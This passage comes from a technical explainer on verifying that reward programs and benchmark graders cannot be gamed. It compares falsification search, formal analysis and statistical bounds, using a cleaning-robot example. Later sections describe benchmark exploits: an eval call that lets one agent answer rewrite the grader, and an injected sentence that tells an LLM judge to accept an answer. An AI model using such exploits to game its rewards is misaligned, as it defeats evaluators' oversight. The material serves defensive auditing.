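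The sensor has 65,536 possible readings, so finding the error code takes 32,768.5 tries on average. A search that tests 1,500 different readings, always with a dirty floor, has a 2.3% chance of including the error code, so it would find no counterexample almost 98% of the time, even though the flaw exists.

The theorem assumes that the searcher has no idea where the counterexample is. That may be too pessimistic for this code, because 57,005 in hexadecimal is DEAD, and programmers often use such words as markers. A person or a language model that tried well-known constants first might find it quickly. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured a similar advantage on AT1. A small language model that saw only numbered inputs and robustness values needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten runs. With the formula and signal names in the prompt, it needed 1.4 on average and never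 failed. Neither familiarity with common constants nor access to the formula and signal names would help find an arbitrary code such as 41,382.

Less extreme flatness is common. Some of the transmission requirements concern the selected gear, which is a whole number, and for these Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that robustness stayed at fixed levels such as 0.5. In their main experiment, the tool found no counterexample to two of these requirements in ten runs each, though it had only 100 simulations per run. Ramezani and colleagues warn that standard Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the values found so far, has difficulty producing a credible model when those values include large constant regions or sudden jumps.

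A formula can also create flatness by combining quantities on different scales. AT6b has the form "if A then B", which is equivalent to "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of two margins. If the engine reaches 3,500 rpm, the first margin is 500, while the second is 50 minus the car's top speed and can't exceed 50. The robustness is therefore 500 however fast the car goes, and it gives the search no information about the car's speed until the search has brought the engine speed down. ForeSee was built to avoid this problem by using margins for some parts of the formula and true or false for the rest.

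Graders that return only pass or fail are flat in the same way, because they give every rejected submission the same score, however close it came to passing. An auditor with access to the individual tests could count how many a submission passes, which would give the optimiser at least some direction.

### Inputs that the search cannot express

FalCAuN's short list of pedal values probably helped it on AT1, but it may also be why the tool failed on AT6b, which random search refuted in every trial. ATheNA's hint for AT6b was to keep the average throttle near 45%. FalCAuN can hold the throttle at 50% or switch between its three values every two seconds, but cannot hold it at 45%.

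Whether a search finds a counterexample also depends on the shape of the input signal. Requirement AT51 is that the car stays in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. ConBO-LS found no counterexample in ten trials when it used smooth curves between its control points, but it found one in every trial, after about ten simulations, when the pedal inputs jumped from one constant level to the next. The same change took random search from one success in ten trials to ten. The rules of instance 1 allow such jumps, so these counterexamples were always permitted inputs, but the teams' choice of curves had made them hard or impossible to reach.

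The competition's NNx requirement, for a neural network that controls the position of a levitating magnet, shows how little one can conclude when several tools all fail. On instance 1 in 2026, ARIsTEO, ForeSee and ConBO-LS found no counterexample in ten trials each. The table also shows zero for random search, but that may not be a real result, because the table's random-search figures match those of the previous year, when Khandait and colleagues wrote that nobody had run random search on NNx in this format.

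Those thirty trials without a counterexample could not settle whether NNx was true, and other searches have shown that it is false. In 2025, FReaK found counterexamples in all ten of its trials, after 192 simulations on average. The language-model tool of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found one at its first attempt in every run. Even random search found one in eight of ten trials on instance 2, where the input must consist of exactly three constant segments. Instance 1 also allows those inputs, so the same counterexamples apply there. The agreement between the three tools in 2026 was no evidence that NNx was true.

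### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Some optimisers are proven to converge to the global minimum, but a proof of convergence in the limit does not guarantee that an auditor's finite search has found it. Simulated annealing, the usual example, accepts some steps that make the result worse, but does so less often as the search goes on. With a suitable schedule, the probability that it ends up near the best point approaches one as the number of steps goes to infinity.

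A real search stops after finitely many steps, and the convergence proof doesn't give a number of steps by which a violation would have been found. *Simulated Annealing* (2007), which aims to provide finite-time guarantees, notes that on a continuous domain the probability of having visited a global optimum is zero after any finite number of steps. This is less of a problem for falsification than it sounds, because the auditor needs only some input that violates the property, not the worst one.

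Random search has the same weakness. If a share p of all inputs are counterexamples, the probability that n random draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows for any p above zero. For the robot, p is about 1 in 66,000, so a 99% chance of hitting the error code takes roughly 300,000 draws. But the auditor needs to know p to do this calculation, and an auditor who already knew that p was above zero would not need the search. Methods such as Part-X attach probabilities to a finite search, but they require further assumptions.

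### When finding nothing is a proof

The simplest exception is when the auditor tests every input in a finite space. Suppose the robot's camera reports the clean share as a whole percentage. There are 99 possible values of c below 0.99 and 65,536 sensor readings, which makes 6,488,064 inputs. A computer can run six lines of code on all of them in seconds or minutes. This test would certainly find the error code in the original program, and it would prove the audit property for the version without that branch.

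The proof depends on the list being complete. If c can be any double-precision number, the usual format for decimals in a computer, there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ values between 0 and 1. Testing each of them with every sensor reading would take around ten million years at a billion tests a second. The proof also requires the program to return the same reward whenever it gets the same input. A grader that enforces a time limit or calls a language model might accept an answer on one run and reject it on another, so testing each input once would not be a proof.

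A system with memory is harder to check because its response depends on its whole history, and the number of possible histories is unlimited. Black-box checking, an existing method that Waga combined with robustness-guided search, learns a finite-state model of the system from tests and checks the property on that model. If the auditor knows an upper limit on the number of states in the real system, a finite set of further tests can prove that the model matches the system. Waga concedes that without such a limit, a verdict that the property holds can be wrong.

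Proof by testing is also possible in an infinite space if the auditor knows a limit on how fast robustness can change. With a Lipschitz constant L, the robustness values of two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L × d, so each test also limits how low robustness can be at nearby inputs. If a tested input has a robustness of 5 and L is 12, no input within 0.1 of it can have a robustness below 5 − 1.2 = 3.8.

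The last line of the robot's program returns 12c(1 − c). The robustness is 10 − 12c(1 − c), and its slope, 24c − 12, stays between −12 and 12 for c between 0 and 1, so L is 12. The auditor runs this line alone at six points, because the full program returns 10 from an earlier branch when c is 1.

| c | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 10.00 | 8.08 | 7.12 | 7.12 | 8.08 | 10.00 |

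No value of c is more than 0.1 from a tested point, so robustness at an untested point can be at most 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 lower than at the nearest test. The lowest value in the table is 7.12, so robustness is at least 5.92 everywhere on this branch. That proves the property for the branch, including the infinitely many values of c that nobody tested. (The true minimum is 7, at c = 0.5. A single test there would also have been enough, since no point is more than 0.5 away and 7 − 12 × 0.5 = 1.)

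The constant L has to come from a source other than the tests. The steepest slope between neighbouring points in the table is 9.6, so an auditor who estimated L from these results would get too low a value, and any proof using it would be invalid. An overestimate keeps the proof valid but requires more tests. With L = 100, nine evenly spaced points would still be enough for a proof on this branch. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) studies optimisers that return a guaranteed limit on their own error, and assumes the user already has a valid L. It adds that the smallest valid constant is rarely known exactly for practical black-box problems. For the robot, the auditor got L by differentiating a line of source code, which is not possible with a black box.

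The number of simulations needed also rises steeply with the number of inputs. Trying six values for each of the ten numbers in the transmission example would require about 60 million simulations (6¹⁰). At one second each, that would take almost two years.

The method fails on the equality test on s, even though s is a single number. If c is 0, robustness is 10 at a reading of 57,004 and 0 at 57,005, so a valid L for s must be at least 10 per unit. Any untested reading is at least one unit from the nearest tested one, and robustness never exceeds 10, so the guaranteed minimum at an untested reading is never above zero. The grid can prove the property only if it includes all 65,536 readings, which is exhaustive enumeration again. To rule out an error code without trying every reading, the auditor has to analyse the source code.

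## What abstract interpretation and model checking prove

An analysis of the source code can cover all 65,536 sensor readings without testing any of them, because it computes with whole sets of inputs. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the general theory of such analyses, called abstract interpretation, in the late 1970s.

The exact set of rewards that a program can return is often too hard to compute, so the analysis computes a larger set, called an over-approximation, that is certain to contain it. If nothing in the larger set breaks the audit property, then the program can't break it either, and the analysis reports "proved". Otherwise, the analysis raises an alarm, which may be false because the larger set can include rewards that the program never returns.

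A sound analysis misses no violation in its model, but it may warn of violations that don't exist. Smaragdakis writes that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder", because every program with the bug sets off an alarm. A falsification search, by contrast, can miss violations, but the counterexamples it finds are real.

### Why no tool is right about every program

The ideal tool would have no false alarms and no missed violations. For programs in general, such a tool is impossible. To see why, take any program P and build a reward program around it:

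```
def reward(c, s):
    P()
    return 10
```

If P finishes, an untouched floor earns 10, which violates the audit property. If P runs forever, the function never returns a reward, so it never violates the property. A tool that could decide the audit property for every reward program could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

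*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) lists what a tool can give up in response. The tool may need a person's help with the proof, handle only some programs, or sometimes raise false alarms or fail to finish. Abstract interpretation can raise false alarms. Model checking, in its original form, handles only systems with finitely many states.

A tool can still settle particular programs. The robot's six lines contain no loop, and several methods can settle them completely.

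### Interval analysis of the cleaning robot

The simplest useful abstraction replaces each variable's set of possible values with an interval, defined by its lowest and highest values. To check that the reward stays under 10 whenever c is under 0.99, the analysis starts with c between 0 and 0.99 and s between 0 and 65,535, then follows both branches of every "if".

| Place in the original program | c | s | Reward |
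|---|---|---|---|
| Error-code branch | 0 to 0.99 | 57,005 | 10 |
| Finished-floor branch | No possible value | No possible value | Never reached |
| Last line | 0 to 0.99 | 0 to 65,535 | 0 to 11.88 |

On the first line, the analysis checks whether a reading between 0 and 65,535 can equal 57,005. It can, so the branch that gives a reward of 10 is reachable with a dirty floor, and the analysis raises a true alarm. It takes the number from the source code, so an arbitrary value such as 41,382 would be no harder to find.

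The finished-floor branch runs only if c is at least 0.99, which the starting range excludes. On the last line, s can no longer be 57,005, but the range of s stays the same because an interval can't leave out a value in its middle. This doesn't affect the result, because the last line doesn't use s.

The last line multiplies 12c by 1 − c. The first factor lies between 0 and 11.88 and the second between 0.01 and 1, so the analysis computes an upper bound of 11.88 for their product. This is above 10 and raises a second alarm, although the true maximum is 3. The bound is too high because interval analysis treats the two factors as unrelated. The product could get close to 11.88 only if c were almost 0.99 in the first factor and 0 in the second.

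An auditor can learn very little from the final range alone. For the original program, the analysis combines the two reachable branches into a range of 0 to 11.88. Deleting the error-code branch removes the flaw but leaves the range unchanged, so the auditor also needs to know which line caused each alarm.

False alarms also depend on how the programmer writes the code. The expression 3 − 12(c − 0.5)² equals 12c(1 − c) for every c, but interval analysis gives it a ceiling of at most 5.94, which proves the property. If the last line is `return 3 * c`, the ceiling is 2.97, which proves the property immediately. Splitting the range of c into smaller pieces can also clear the alarm without changing the code.

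More expressive abstractions track relations between variables. Polyhedra, an example from Urban and Miné, can record linear relations such as "x is never more than y", but they require much more computation. They would still have to be combined with another technique to handle the robot's last line, because a product of two variable quantities isn't linear. Astrée, an analyser for aircraft software, combines more than 40 abstractions, and Urban and Miné report that it handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. But its designers chose those abstractions for one kind of C code, so its record is a poor guide to how well an analyser would handle a grader that parses free text.

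Loops need a further approximation. Suppose a reward program pays 3 points for each clean room in a three-room flat:

```
total = 0
for room in range(3):
    if is_clean(room):
        total = total + 3
return total
```

The total can never exceed 9. But separate intervals for `total` and `room` don't record how the two are connected, so after each round the analysis must allow for another 3 points. The range for `total` grows to 0–3, 0–6, 0–9, 0–12 and so on. To make sure it finishes, the analysis uses *widening*, which replaces a bound that keeps growing with a looser one that won't need further changes, in this case infinity. The analysis then stops but raises a false alarm. If the last line were `return min(total, 9)`, the analysis would recover the ceiling of 9 and prove that the reward stays under 10.

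### Model checking

The interval analysis allowed for every sensor reading, whether or not the robot could cause it. To find out what the robot can cause, the auditor needs a model of the robot and its surroundings. If the model has finitely many states, a model checker can explore all of them.

For example, suppose the sensor breaks after 20 knocks against a wall and then returns the error code permanently. At each step the robot can either clean another 1% of the floor or knock the sensor. A state records the percentage cleaned, from 0 to 100, and the number of knocks, from 0 to 20, so there are 2,121 states. The checker starts with a dirty floor and a working sensor, finds every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and continues until no new states appear. It computes the reward in each state. With the original reward program, it finds a violation after 20 steps and can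 report the path, which is 20 knocks in a row.

Suppose the manufacturer now encloses the sensor so that the robot cannot break it. The checker can prove that the error-code branch never gives a reward in this model, although an interval analysis of the code alone would still raise an alarm. Model checking can therefore support the behaviour claim as well as the code claim. Urban and Miné stress that model checking's guarantees hold for the model, not necessarily for the original system. If the real robot could also trigger the error code by draining its battery, the proof would not cover this because the model has no battery. Likewise, a violation in the model is a counterexample to the reward program only if the real system can follow the same path.

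The number of states also grows quickly. Adding ten doors, each open or closed, multiplies the 2,121 states by 1,024, to more than two million. Symbolic model checkers handle this growth by representing large sets of states compactly instead of listing them. Another method builds a coarse model from the source code and refines it whenever the checker finds a violation that the program cannot produce. Microsoft has used this method to check Windows device drivers, though Urban and Miné note that the refinement sometimes never ends.

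### When a bounded check becomes a proof

Bounded model checking explores only the first k steps of a program. A common method is to write these steps as a formula that is true exactly when they contain a violation, then use a solver to look for values that make the formula true. If there are none, no run of k steps or fewer violates the property.

For the robot with the breakable sensor, bounded model checking finds no counterexample at any bound up to 19 and finds the violation at 20. The result at 19 is stronger than a search that found nothing, because it covers every possible sequence of 19 actions, but it doesn't prove that the robot is safe.

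A k-step check becomes a proof if the auditor can show that k steps are enough to reach every reachable state. In this model the state furthest from the start has a clean floor and 20 knocks, which takes 120 steps to reach, so a check with k = 120 is enough. More generally, a shortest route never visits the same state twice, so N − 1 steps are enough for any model with N states. For the robot that gives 2,120 steps, which is sufficient but far more than the 120 needed.

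Many reinforcement learning environments end an episode after a fixed number of steps, which gives the check a natural bound. If every episode lasts 15 steps and starts with a new sensor, a check up to 15 steps is a proof for this model. The check is no longer a proof if damage carries over between episodes, because the robot can then spread its 20 knocks over two episodes.

The robot's reward program has no loop, so checking one pass through it covers every case. An auditor could use a solver to look for values of c and s that satisfy the input limits and give a reward of at least 10 with c under 0.99. For the original program, the solver would return a reading of 57,005 together with some share of dirty floor. Without the error-code branch, no c makes 12c(1 − c) at least 10, so the solver could prove the property where interval analysis raised a false alarm. On larger programs with complicated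 arithmetic, a solver can take longer than an auditor can wait.

### Checking a reward function for a self-driving car

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) applied model checking to a reward design before training. A simulated car had to turn left at an intersection and reach a goal area without getting too close to other traffic. Gu described the rewards with a *reward automaton*, a small state machine whose current state determines how each reward changes. In normal driving, the rewards for safety, progress and comfort all rise at the same rate. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety reward falls and the other two stay the same.

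Gu then wrote properties for the model checker UPPAAL. One requires that in every reachable unsafe state, the weighted sum of the three rewards is zero or less, so that progress and comfort cannot make up for dangerous driving. The checks took less than 20 seconds in total and exposed mistakes in the weights, including cases where the accumulated reward for progress exceeded the penalty for unsafe situations. Gu also trained the car with an ordinary reward formula whose weights came from this work. UPPAAL checked the properties on the automaton, so the results guided the formula's design but did not prove it correct.

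This is a small demonstration on one driving scenario, and the approach scales poorly. With an earlier version of the same tool, Gu and colleagues found that the time needed to compute a safe controller grew exponentially with the driving time. UPPAAL's exhaustive analysis also cannot use floating-point numbers, so Gu represented quantities such as speed as whole numbers with a fixed scale.

The same experiments show how a proof can fail outside its model. UPPAAL can compute a *safety shield*, a set of permitted actions that guarantees safety in the model. Gu deliberately made the model coarse, keeping only one digit after the decimal point and letting the car sense its surroundings every two time units. In simulations under the shield computed from this model, the car still came closer to an obstacle than the safe distance, because the sensing could miss critical moments. With finer settings,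 the car kept a safe distance in all 100 simulated runs, and Gu used those settings for the remaining experiments. The evidence that the finer model was accurate enough therefore came from a search that found no violations.

### Python features that analysers skip

A reader who sees "proved" in an analyser's report also needs to know which parts of the language the analyser covers. According to the 2015 article *In Defense of Soundiness*, its contributors knew of no realistic whole-program analyser without deliberate gaps. Such tools typically handle most of a language soundly but assume that certain difficult features do less than they can. The article calls these analyses "soundy" and recommends that researchers state the gaps clearly.

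The standard example is `eval`, which runs a piece of text as program code. If the text comes from outside the program, that code could do almost anything. An analyser that allowed for every possibility would raise so many alarms that nobody would use it, so many analysers treat `eval` as doing nothing. *In Defense of Soundiness* argues that this is acceptable for tools that only look for bugs or help programmers edit code.

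It is unsafe to assume that a grader's `eval` call is harmless, because it may run an agent's answer as code. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in AgentBench, a benchmark for AI agents, whose grader for database tasks passed some answers to `eval`. A single answer could therefore replace the grader's comparison function with one that always returned "correct", and every later answer would pass. An analysis that treated `eval` as harmless would miss this exploit.

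Mopsa, a research analyser based on abstract interpretation, reports the gap more explicitly. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2020) designed its Python analysis to be sound for programs without recursive functions, `eval`, `super`, metaclasses or asynchronous operators. If a program uses one of these features, Mopsa raises a separate alarm that its result may be unsound. According to the project's website, Mopsa also lists any assumptions behind a result. An auditor can use these warnings to decide what to rewrite. For example, Wang and colleagues recommend in their checklist that `eval` be replaced with a parser that accepts only data.

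The exceptions still rule out some ordinary Python. A mathematics grader that compares nested expressions may well be recursive, and `super` is common in programs that use classes. *An Executable Structural Operational Formal Semantics for Python* (2021) reports that Mopsa passed 138 of 536 tests of Python's behaviour, failed 106 and gave incomplete results on the other 292. Over-approximation can cause a failure even where Mopsa models Python correctly. Mopsa has had years of development since then, and *Try-Mopsa* (2025) still lists Python as a supported language, but these results are a reason for an auditor to try the analyser on the actual grader before relying on it.

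How much the gaps matter depends on the code. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* tested Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform, on six open-source projects. Clousot analysed 33% of the methods (a program's functions) soundly and made unsound assumptions in the rest. When the researchers ran the code, those assumptions were false in 2% to 26% of the remaining methods. The true share could be higher, because a run reveals only the violations that occur in it.

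### Code and components outside the model

Graders also call libraries, which may contain code in other languages. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2021) report in *A Multi Language Static Analysis of Python Programs with Native C Extensions* that one in five of the 200 most-downloaded Python libraries on GitHub contains C code. Analysers often replace such code with a stub, a short description of what the external function is supposed to do, and if the stub is wrong, the proof may be wrong too. They extended Mopsa to analyse the Python and C code together, and it could process tests of real libraries with a few thousand lines of code in a few minutes.

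Arithmetic can cause a subtler mismatch, because some tools use exact real numbers while programs use rounded ones. Suppose a grader passes any answer whose partial credits add up to more than 0.3. An answer with credits of 0.1 and 0.2 fails in exact arithmetic but passes in Python, where 0.1 + 0.2 evaluates to 0.30000000000000004. Rounding errors this small matter when the property depends on an exact threshold. They don't affect the robot's audit property once the error-code branch is gone, because the reward then stays 7 below the limit. Astrée and some other analysers account for rounding, so the auditor should check which kind of arithmetic a proof uses.

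A language model judge is harder to include in the analysis. The analysis can allow for any verdict on any answer, but then it cannot prove that the judge rejects wrong answers. If it assumes that the verdicts are correct, the proof holds only if they are. Wang and colleagues found that WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, pastes the agent's answer directly into the judge's instructions without marking where the answer begins. An agent could therefore include a sentence telling the judge to accept the answer. The analysis can still prove some properties that hold whatever the judge decides. For instance, if the code returns zero for an empty answer before it calls the judge, the analysis can prove that empty answers get no reward.

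The proof usually doesn't cover the simulator either. If a simulator bug lets the robot drive through a wall and credits it with cleaning the next room, the reward program receives a wrong value of c.

### Errors in the analyser

Monat and colleagues describe Mopsa's Python analysis as sound "up to implementation errors", and the same caveat applies to every analyser. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) provides some evidence of how often such errors occur. It reports on a yearly competition in which tools try to prove or refute properties of programs, and the organisers know the correct answers.

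The overall winner for C programs, UAutomizer, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks. It also produced three wrong proofs, declaring flawed programs correct, and reported seven violations that did not exist. In the category that counts only proofs, it had about 3,900 correct proofs for each wrong one. Mopsa had 9,766 correct proofs of C programs and no wrong ones. JBMC, the winner for Java, had a much worse ratio, with 13 wrong proofs and 1,033 solved tasks.

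These error rates are low, but the tools may make more errors on unfamiliar programs, because teams can run their tools on the competition's tasks, inspect the results and fix bugs before the final evaluation. The rates also don't cover Python. Because a wrong proof is a serious error, the competition deducts 32 points for each one and awards 2 for each correct proof.

For many tasks, the competition requires a *witness*, which is evidence for the verdict that a separate program can check. An auditor could ask for a witness too, because a second tool with different code is less likely to contain the same bug. Another option is to prove the analyser correct. Researchers have done this for the analyser Verasco, but Urban and Miné note that it takes a great deal of effort.

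### Scanning for suspicious patterns

Many tools check source code for patterns that often indicate a problem, such as any use of `eval`, without attempting a proof. Wang and colleagues include several of these scanners in BenchJack, their system that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark, list its flaws and build a working exploit. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, and the scanners helped the agent find the easier ones.

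Wang and colleagues say that fixed rules do not cover all kinds of flaw effectively and are particularly weak on errors of logic. In one of their examples, from the machine-learning benchmark MLE-bench, the scoring function returns no score if it hits an error, and later code does not treat the missing score as a failure. Each piece looks like ordinary Python, so a rule has no obviously suspicious line to match. A sound analysis could catch the flaw if an auditor specified that a submission without a score must never pass, and if the analyser could handle the rest of the code.

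The robot's reward program would probably pass such a scan too, since it contains nothing more unusual than a comparison with a number. An empty scan report means only that none of the scanner's patterns matched. Unlike a sound analysis, a scanner can miss a violation without reporting that one is possible.

After up to three rounds of attacks and repairs, Wang and colleagues describe two of the benchmarks, WebArena and OSWorld, as "unhackable". Their evidence is that BenchJack could no longer build a working exploit, which does not prove that none exists.

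The table compares what an auditor learns from a search and from a sound analysis.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Example from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | The reward program breaks the property on this input | Whether a policy can produce the input, and how many other violations exist | A dirty floor and a reading of 57,005 earn 10 |
| Clean search | The property held on every input the search tried | Every untried input, unless the auditor has further evidence about them | 1,500 readings without 57,005 among them |
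| Proved | The property holds for every input in the model, provided the analyser is correct | Whether the model matches reality and whether the property is the right one | With `return 3 * c` and no error-code branch, the reward stays under 2.97 for c under 0.99 |
| Alarm | The analysis could not rule out a violation | Whether there is one | The ceiling of 11.88 on a line whose true maximum is 3 |

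## When a clean search supports a statistical bound

Even without a proof, a clean search can limit how common counterexamples are, provided that the auditor chose the tests at random.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the auditor draws every test independently from a fixed test distribution over the possible inputs. Let p be the failure probability, which is the probability that a single test is a counterexample. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

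If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely. The auditor finds the value b at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true p is above b, the probability of a clean run of n tests is below 5%. An auditor who announces "p is at most b" after every clean run will therefore make a false announcement in at most 5% of audits, whatever p is. The 95% confidence refers to this limit on false announcements, not to a 95% probability that this particular program's p is at most b.

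The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so b is roughly 3/n for large n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean tests give a bound of 3%, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million clean tests.

Suppose the auditor tests the cleaning robot's original program, which still contains the error-code branch. The auditor draws 10,000 sensor readings uniformly from the 65,536 possible ones and pairs each with a dirty floor. The true failure probability is 1 in 65,536, so all the tests pass in about 86% of such audits. When they do, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. That statement is correct, since the true rate is nearly 20 times lower, but the program still has the flaw.

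The same thing happened with the speed limit in the falsification competition. Random search found no violations in 15,000 tests, which supports an upper bound of 0.0002 on the probability that a random test breaks the limit, but full throttle still breaks it.

More tests would lower the bound only slowly. To bring it down to 1 in 65,536, the auditor would need about 196,000 clean tests, three times as many as it takes to try every reading once, which would settle the question. No number of random tests brings the bound to zero. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that a tester who finds no vulnerability, even after a year, cannot claim with any confidence that none exists.

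Whether a small p matters depends on how often the program will run. Suppose a training run calls the reward program a million times with dirty floors. Training gives no reason to expect the readings to keep following the auditor's uniform distribution, but even if they did, the robot would encounter the error code about 15 times.

### Conditions for the bound

The derivation needs five conditions:

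1. The program stays the same throughout, including its libraries and any language model it calls.
2. The test distribution stays the same, and the auditor makes claims only about that distribution.
3. The tests are independent, so the result of one does not affect the choice or outcome of another.
4. The pass and fail verdicts are reliable.
5. The auditor decides before testing when the run will end and what will happen after a failure.

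The second condition can be relaxed somewhat. If the auditor draws independent tests from several distributions, say half from ordinary answers and half from deliberately awkward ones, the bound still holds for the average failure probability across the tests, but not for each distribution separately.

A checker can fail completely without any sign of trouble. If it recognises only half of all counterexamples, a clean run bounds only the rate of that half, so the auditor has to double the bound. A monitor that flags only negative robustness would miss the robot's error code even in a test of all 65,536 readings. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, makes the same point about fuzzing and adds that a guarantee covers only flaws that the fuzzer can reach. If a flaw in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, a fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery gives no information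 about it.

The statistical bound still holds when the grader behaves randomly, even though randomness defeats exhaustive testing. In that case, p is the probability of a wrong verdict over both the choice of input and the grader's own randomness. The bound does not hold if the grader's earlier runs affect later ones, for instance because it leaves files behind. For such programs, Böhme recommends using virtual machines or containers to restore exactly the same state before every test.

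An auditor who stops after 6,000 clean tests instead of the planned 10,000 can still use the formula with n = 6,000, because a false bound would still require a clean run long enough to have a probability below 5%. But restarting the count after a failure invalidates the bound. Suppose the failure probability p is 1 in 1,000 and the auditor dismisses each failure as a glitch and starts again. The auditor will eventually get a clean streak of 3,000 tests, after about 19,000 tests on average, so the streak is no evidence that p is low.

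### Three ways to lose the bound

In a falsification search, an optimiser usually chooses each test using the results of earlier ones, so the tests are not independent and the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose the robot's program has a different bug and gives full reward for any reading of 59,000 or more, about 10% of the range. A hill climber starts from a random reading and a random dirty floor, and it changes an input only if the change lowers robustness. If it starts outside the bad range, it gets stuck near c = 0.5, as before, and spends the rest of its 10,000 tests there without changing the reading. This happens in about 90% of searches, and those searches are clean. The formula would then give a bound of 0.0003 when the true rate is 0.1, and the auditor would be wrong in 90% of audits instead of 5%.

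Only the random starting points support a bound here. If the auditor restarts the hill climber 20 times from independent random points, those 20 points give a bound of about 14%. Khandait and colleagues report that ConBO-LS, the Bayesian optimiser in the competition, first samples 100 points and then chooses the rest of its 1,500 one after another. If the first 100 are independent uniform draws, a clean search gives a bound of 3% from those, and the other 1,400 tests don't lower it.

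Optimisers often find flaws that random sampling misses. The formula is too cautious when robustness leads the optimiser towards a flaw and far too generous when robustness leads it away, but a clean result looks the same in both cases. An auditor can instead split the budget between independent random tests, which support a bound, and a guided search for flaws those tests are likely to miss.

Near-duplicate tests cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an auditor writes 50 wrong answers to mathematical problems and produces 10,000 tests by changing the names and numbers in them. If the grader's verdict depends only on the form of the answer, the auditor has effectively run 50 tests, and the bound is 5.8% rather than 0.03%. The same caution probably applies to tests written by a language model, since a model given the same prompt many times may keep producing variations on a few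 ideas.

The third way is to repair the program and retest it until a run comes out clean. Each version that is worse than the bound has up to a 5% chance of passing. If the team tests k versions and releases the first to pass, the chance of releasing a version worse than the bound can approach k times 5%. If ten versions are all slightly worse than the bound and each gets a fresh set of tests, the chance is about 40%.

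A team that expects to test several versions can set a lower error chance for each one in advance. If it plans for at most ten versions, it can allow each one 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the number of tests per version from 3/b to 5.3/b. If it doesn't know how many versions there will be, it can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving, so the total stays below 5%.

No such correction works when a team reuses the tests. If a programmer fixes the inputs that failed and runs the same tests again, the tests will pass whether or not similar inputs still fail. For example, a programmer who adds a special case for 57,005 may leave a second error code in place, and the old tests will pass because they never included that code.

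### Part-X: modelling robustness between the tests

Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X to get a probabilistic guarantee from a guided search. It estimates the share of the input space where robustness is zero or less, which equals the failure probability p when tests are drawn uniformly.

Part-X starts with the whole input space as one region. It tests points spread across the region, then adds more that a Bayesian optimiser selects because they might have low robustness. It fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the robustness at every untested point, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested points.

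Part-X classifies the region as satisfying the property if even the pessimistic end of the predictions is above zero throughout, and as violating it if even the optimistic end is below zero throughout. Otherwise, it divides the region and repeats the process on each part, using a separate model for each because robustness may behave differently in different places. It keeps running some tests in classified regions and reopens a region if new results make its classification doubtful. Part-X stops when the budget runs out or when every region is either classified or at the minimum size.

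Pedrielli and colleagues tried this on the F-16 controller that must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. They ran Part-X 50 times at each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per run. For comparison, they ran 250,000 uniform random simulations in 50 groups.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs with a counterexample | Random groups with a counterexample | Part-X estimate of p | Part-X upper bound |
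|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.00069 | 0.00070 |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.0000049 | 0.000012 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.0000033 | 0.0000093 |
| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.000000004 | 0.00000005 |

At 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random simulations found no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.000012 on the failure probability. Part-X's estimate falls within that bound, and four of its runs also proved that the flaw exists. At 2,350 feet, Part-X's upper bound is 250 times lower than the rule of three could give with the same number of simulations.

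That improvement comes from assumptions about robustness. The theory behind Part-X requires robustness to be bounded, and smooth within each of a set of regions. The first model in each region must pass a check on how well it predicts results that were not used to fit it. The theory also assumes that the model's settings, such as how quickly robustness varies, are known, but users generally have to estimate them from the tests.

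The robot's program shows how a model can fit the tests well and still be wrong. Suppose the floor is always 20% clean and only the reading varies. Unless a test uses the reading 57,005, every result is 8.08. Part-X's formula for the model's variance then gives exactly zero, so the model predicts 8.08 at every reading with no uncertainty, and Part-X would classify the whole range as satisfying the property. Robustness is smooth in pieces, as the theory requires, but one piece contains only the reading 57,005.

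Part-X was also the only tool to report probabilistic guarantees in the 2026 competition, and some of its figures cannot be right. Under requirement AT52, the car must stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With the fixed input format, Part-X found counterexamples in all ten trials, yet its 95% upper bound on their share of the input space is zero. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find one in the same format, which suggests a share of over 1%. Part-X also found counterexamples to CCx, a requirement on the gaps between five cars, and gave an upper bound of zero. For CC4, another requirement on those cars, Part-X found no counterexamples and gave an upper bound of zero, but ForeSee found counterexamples in eight of ten trials. Khandait and colleagues print the bounds without analysing them in depth.

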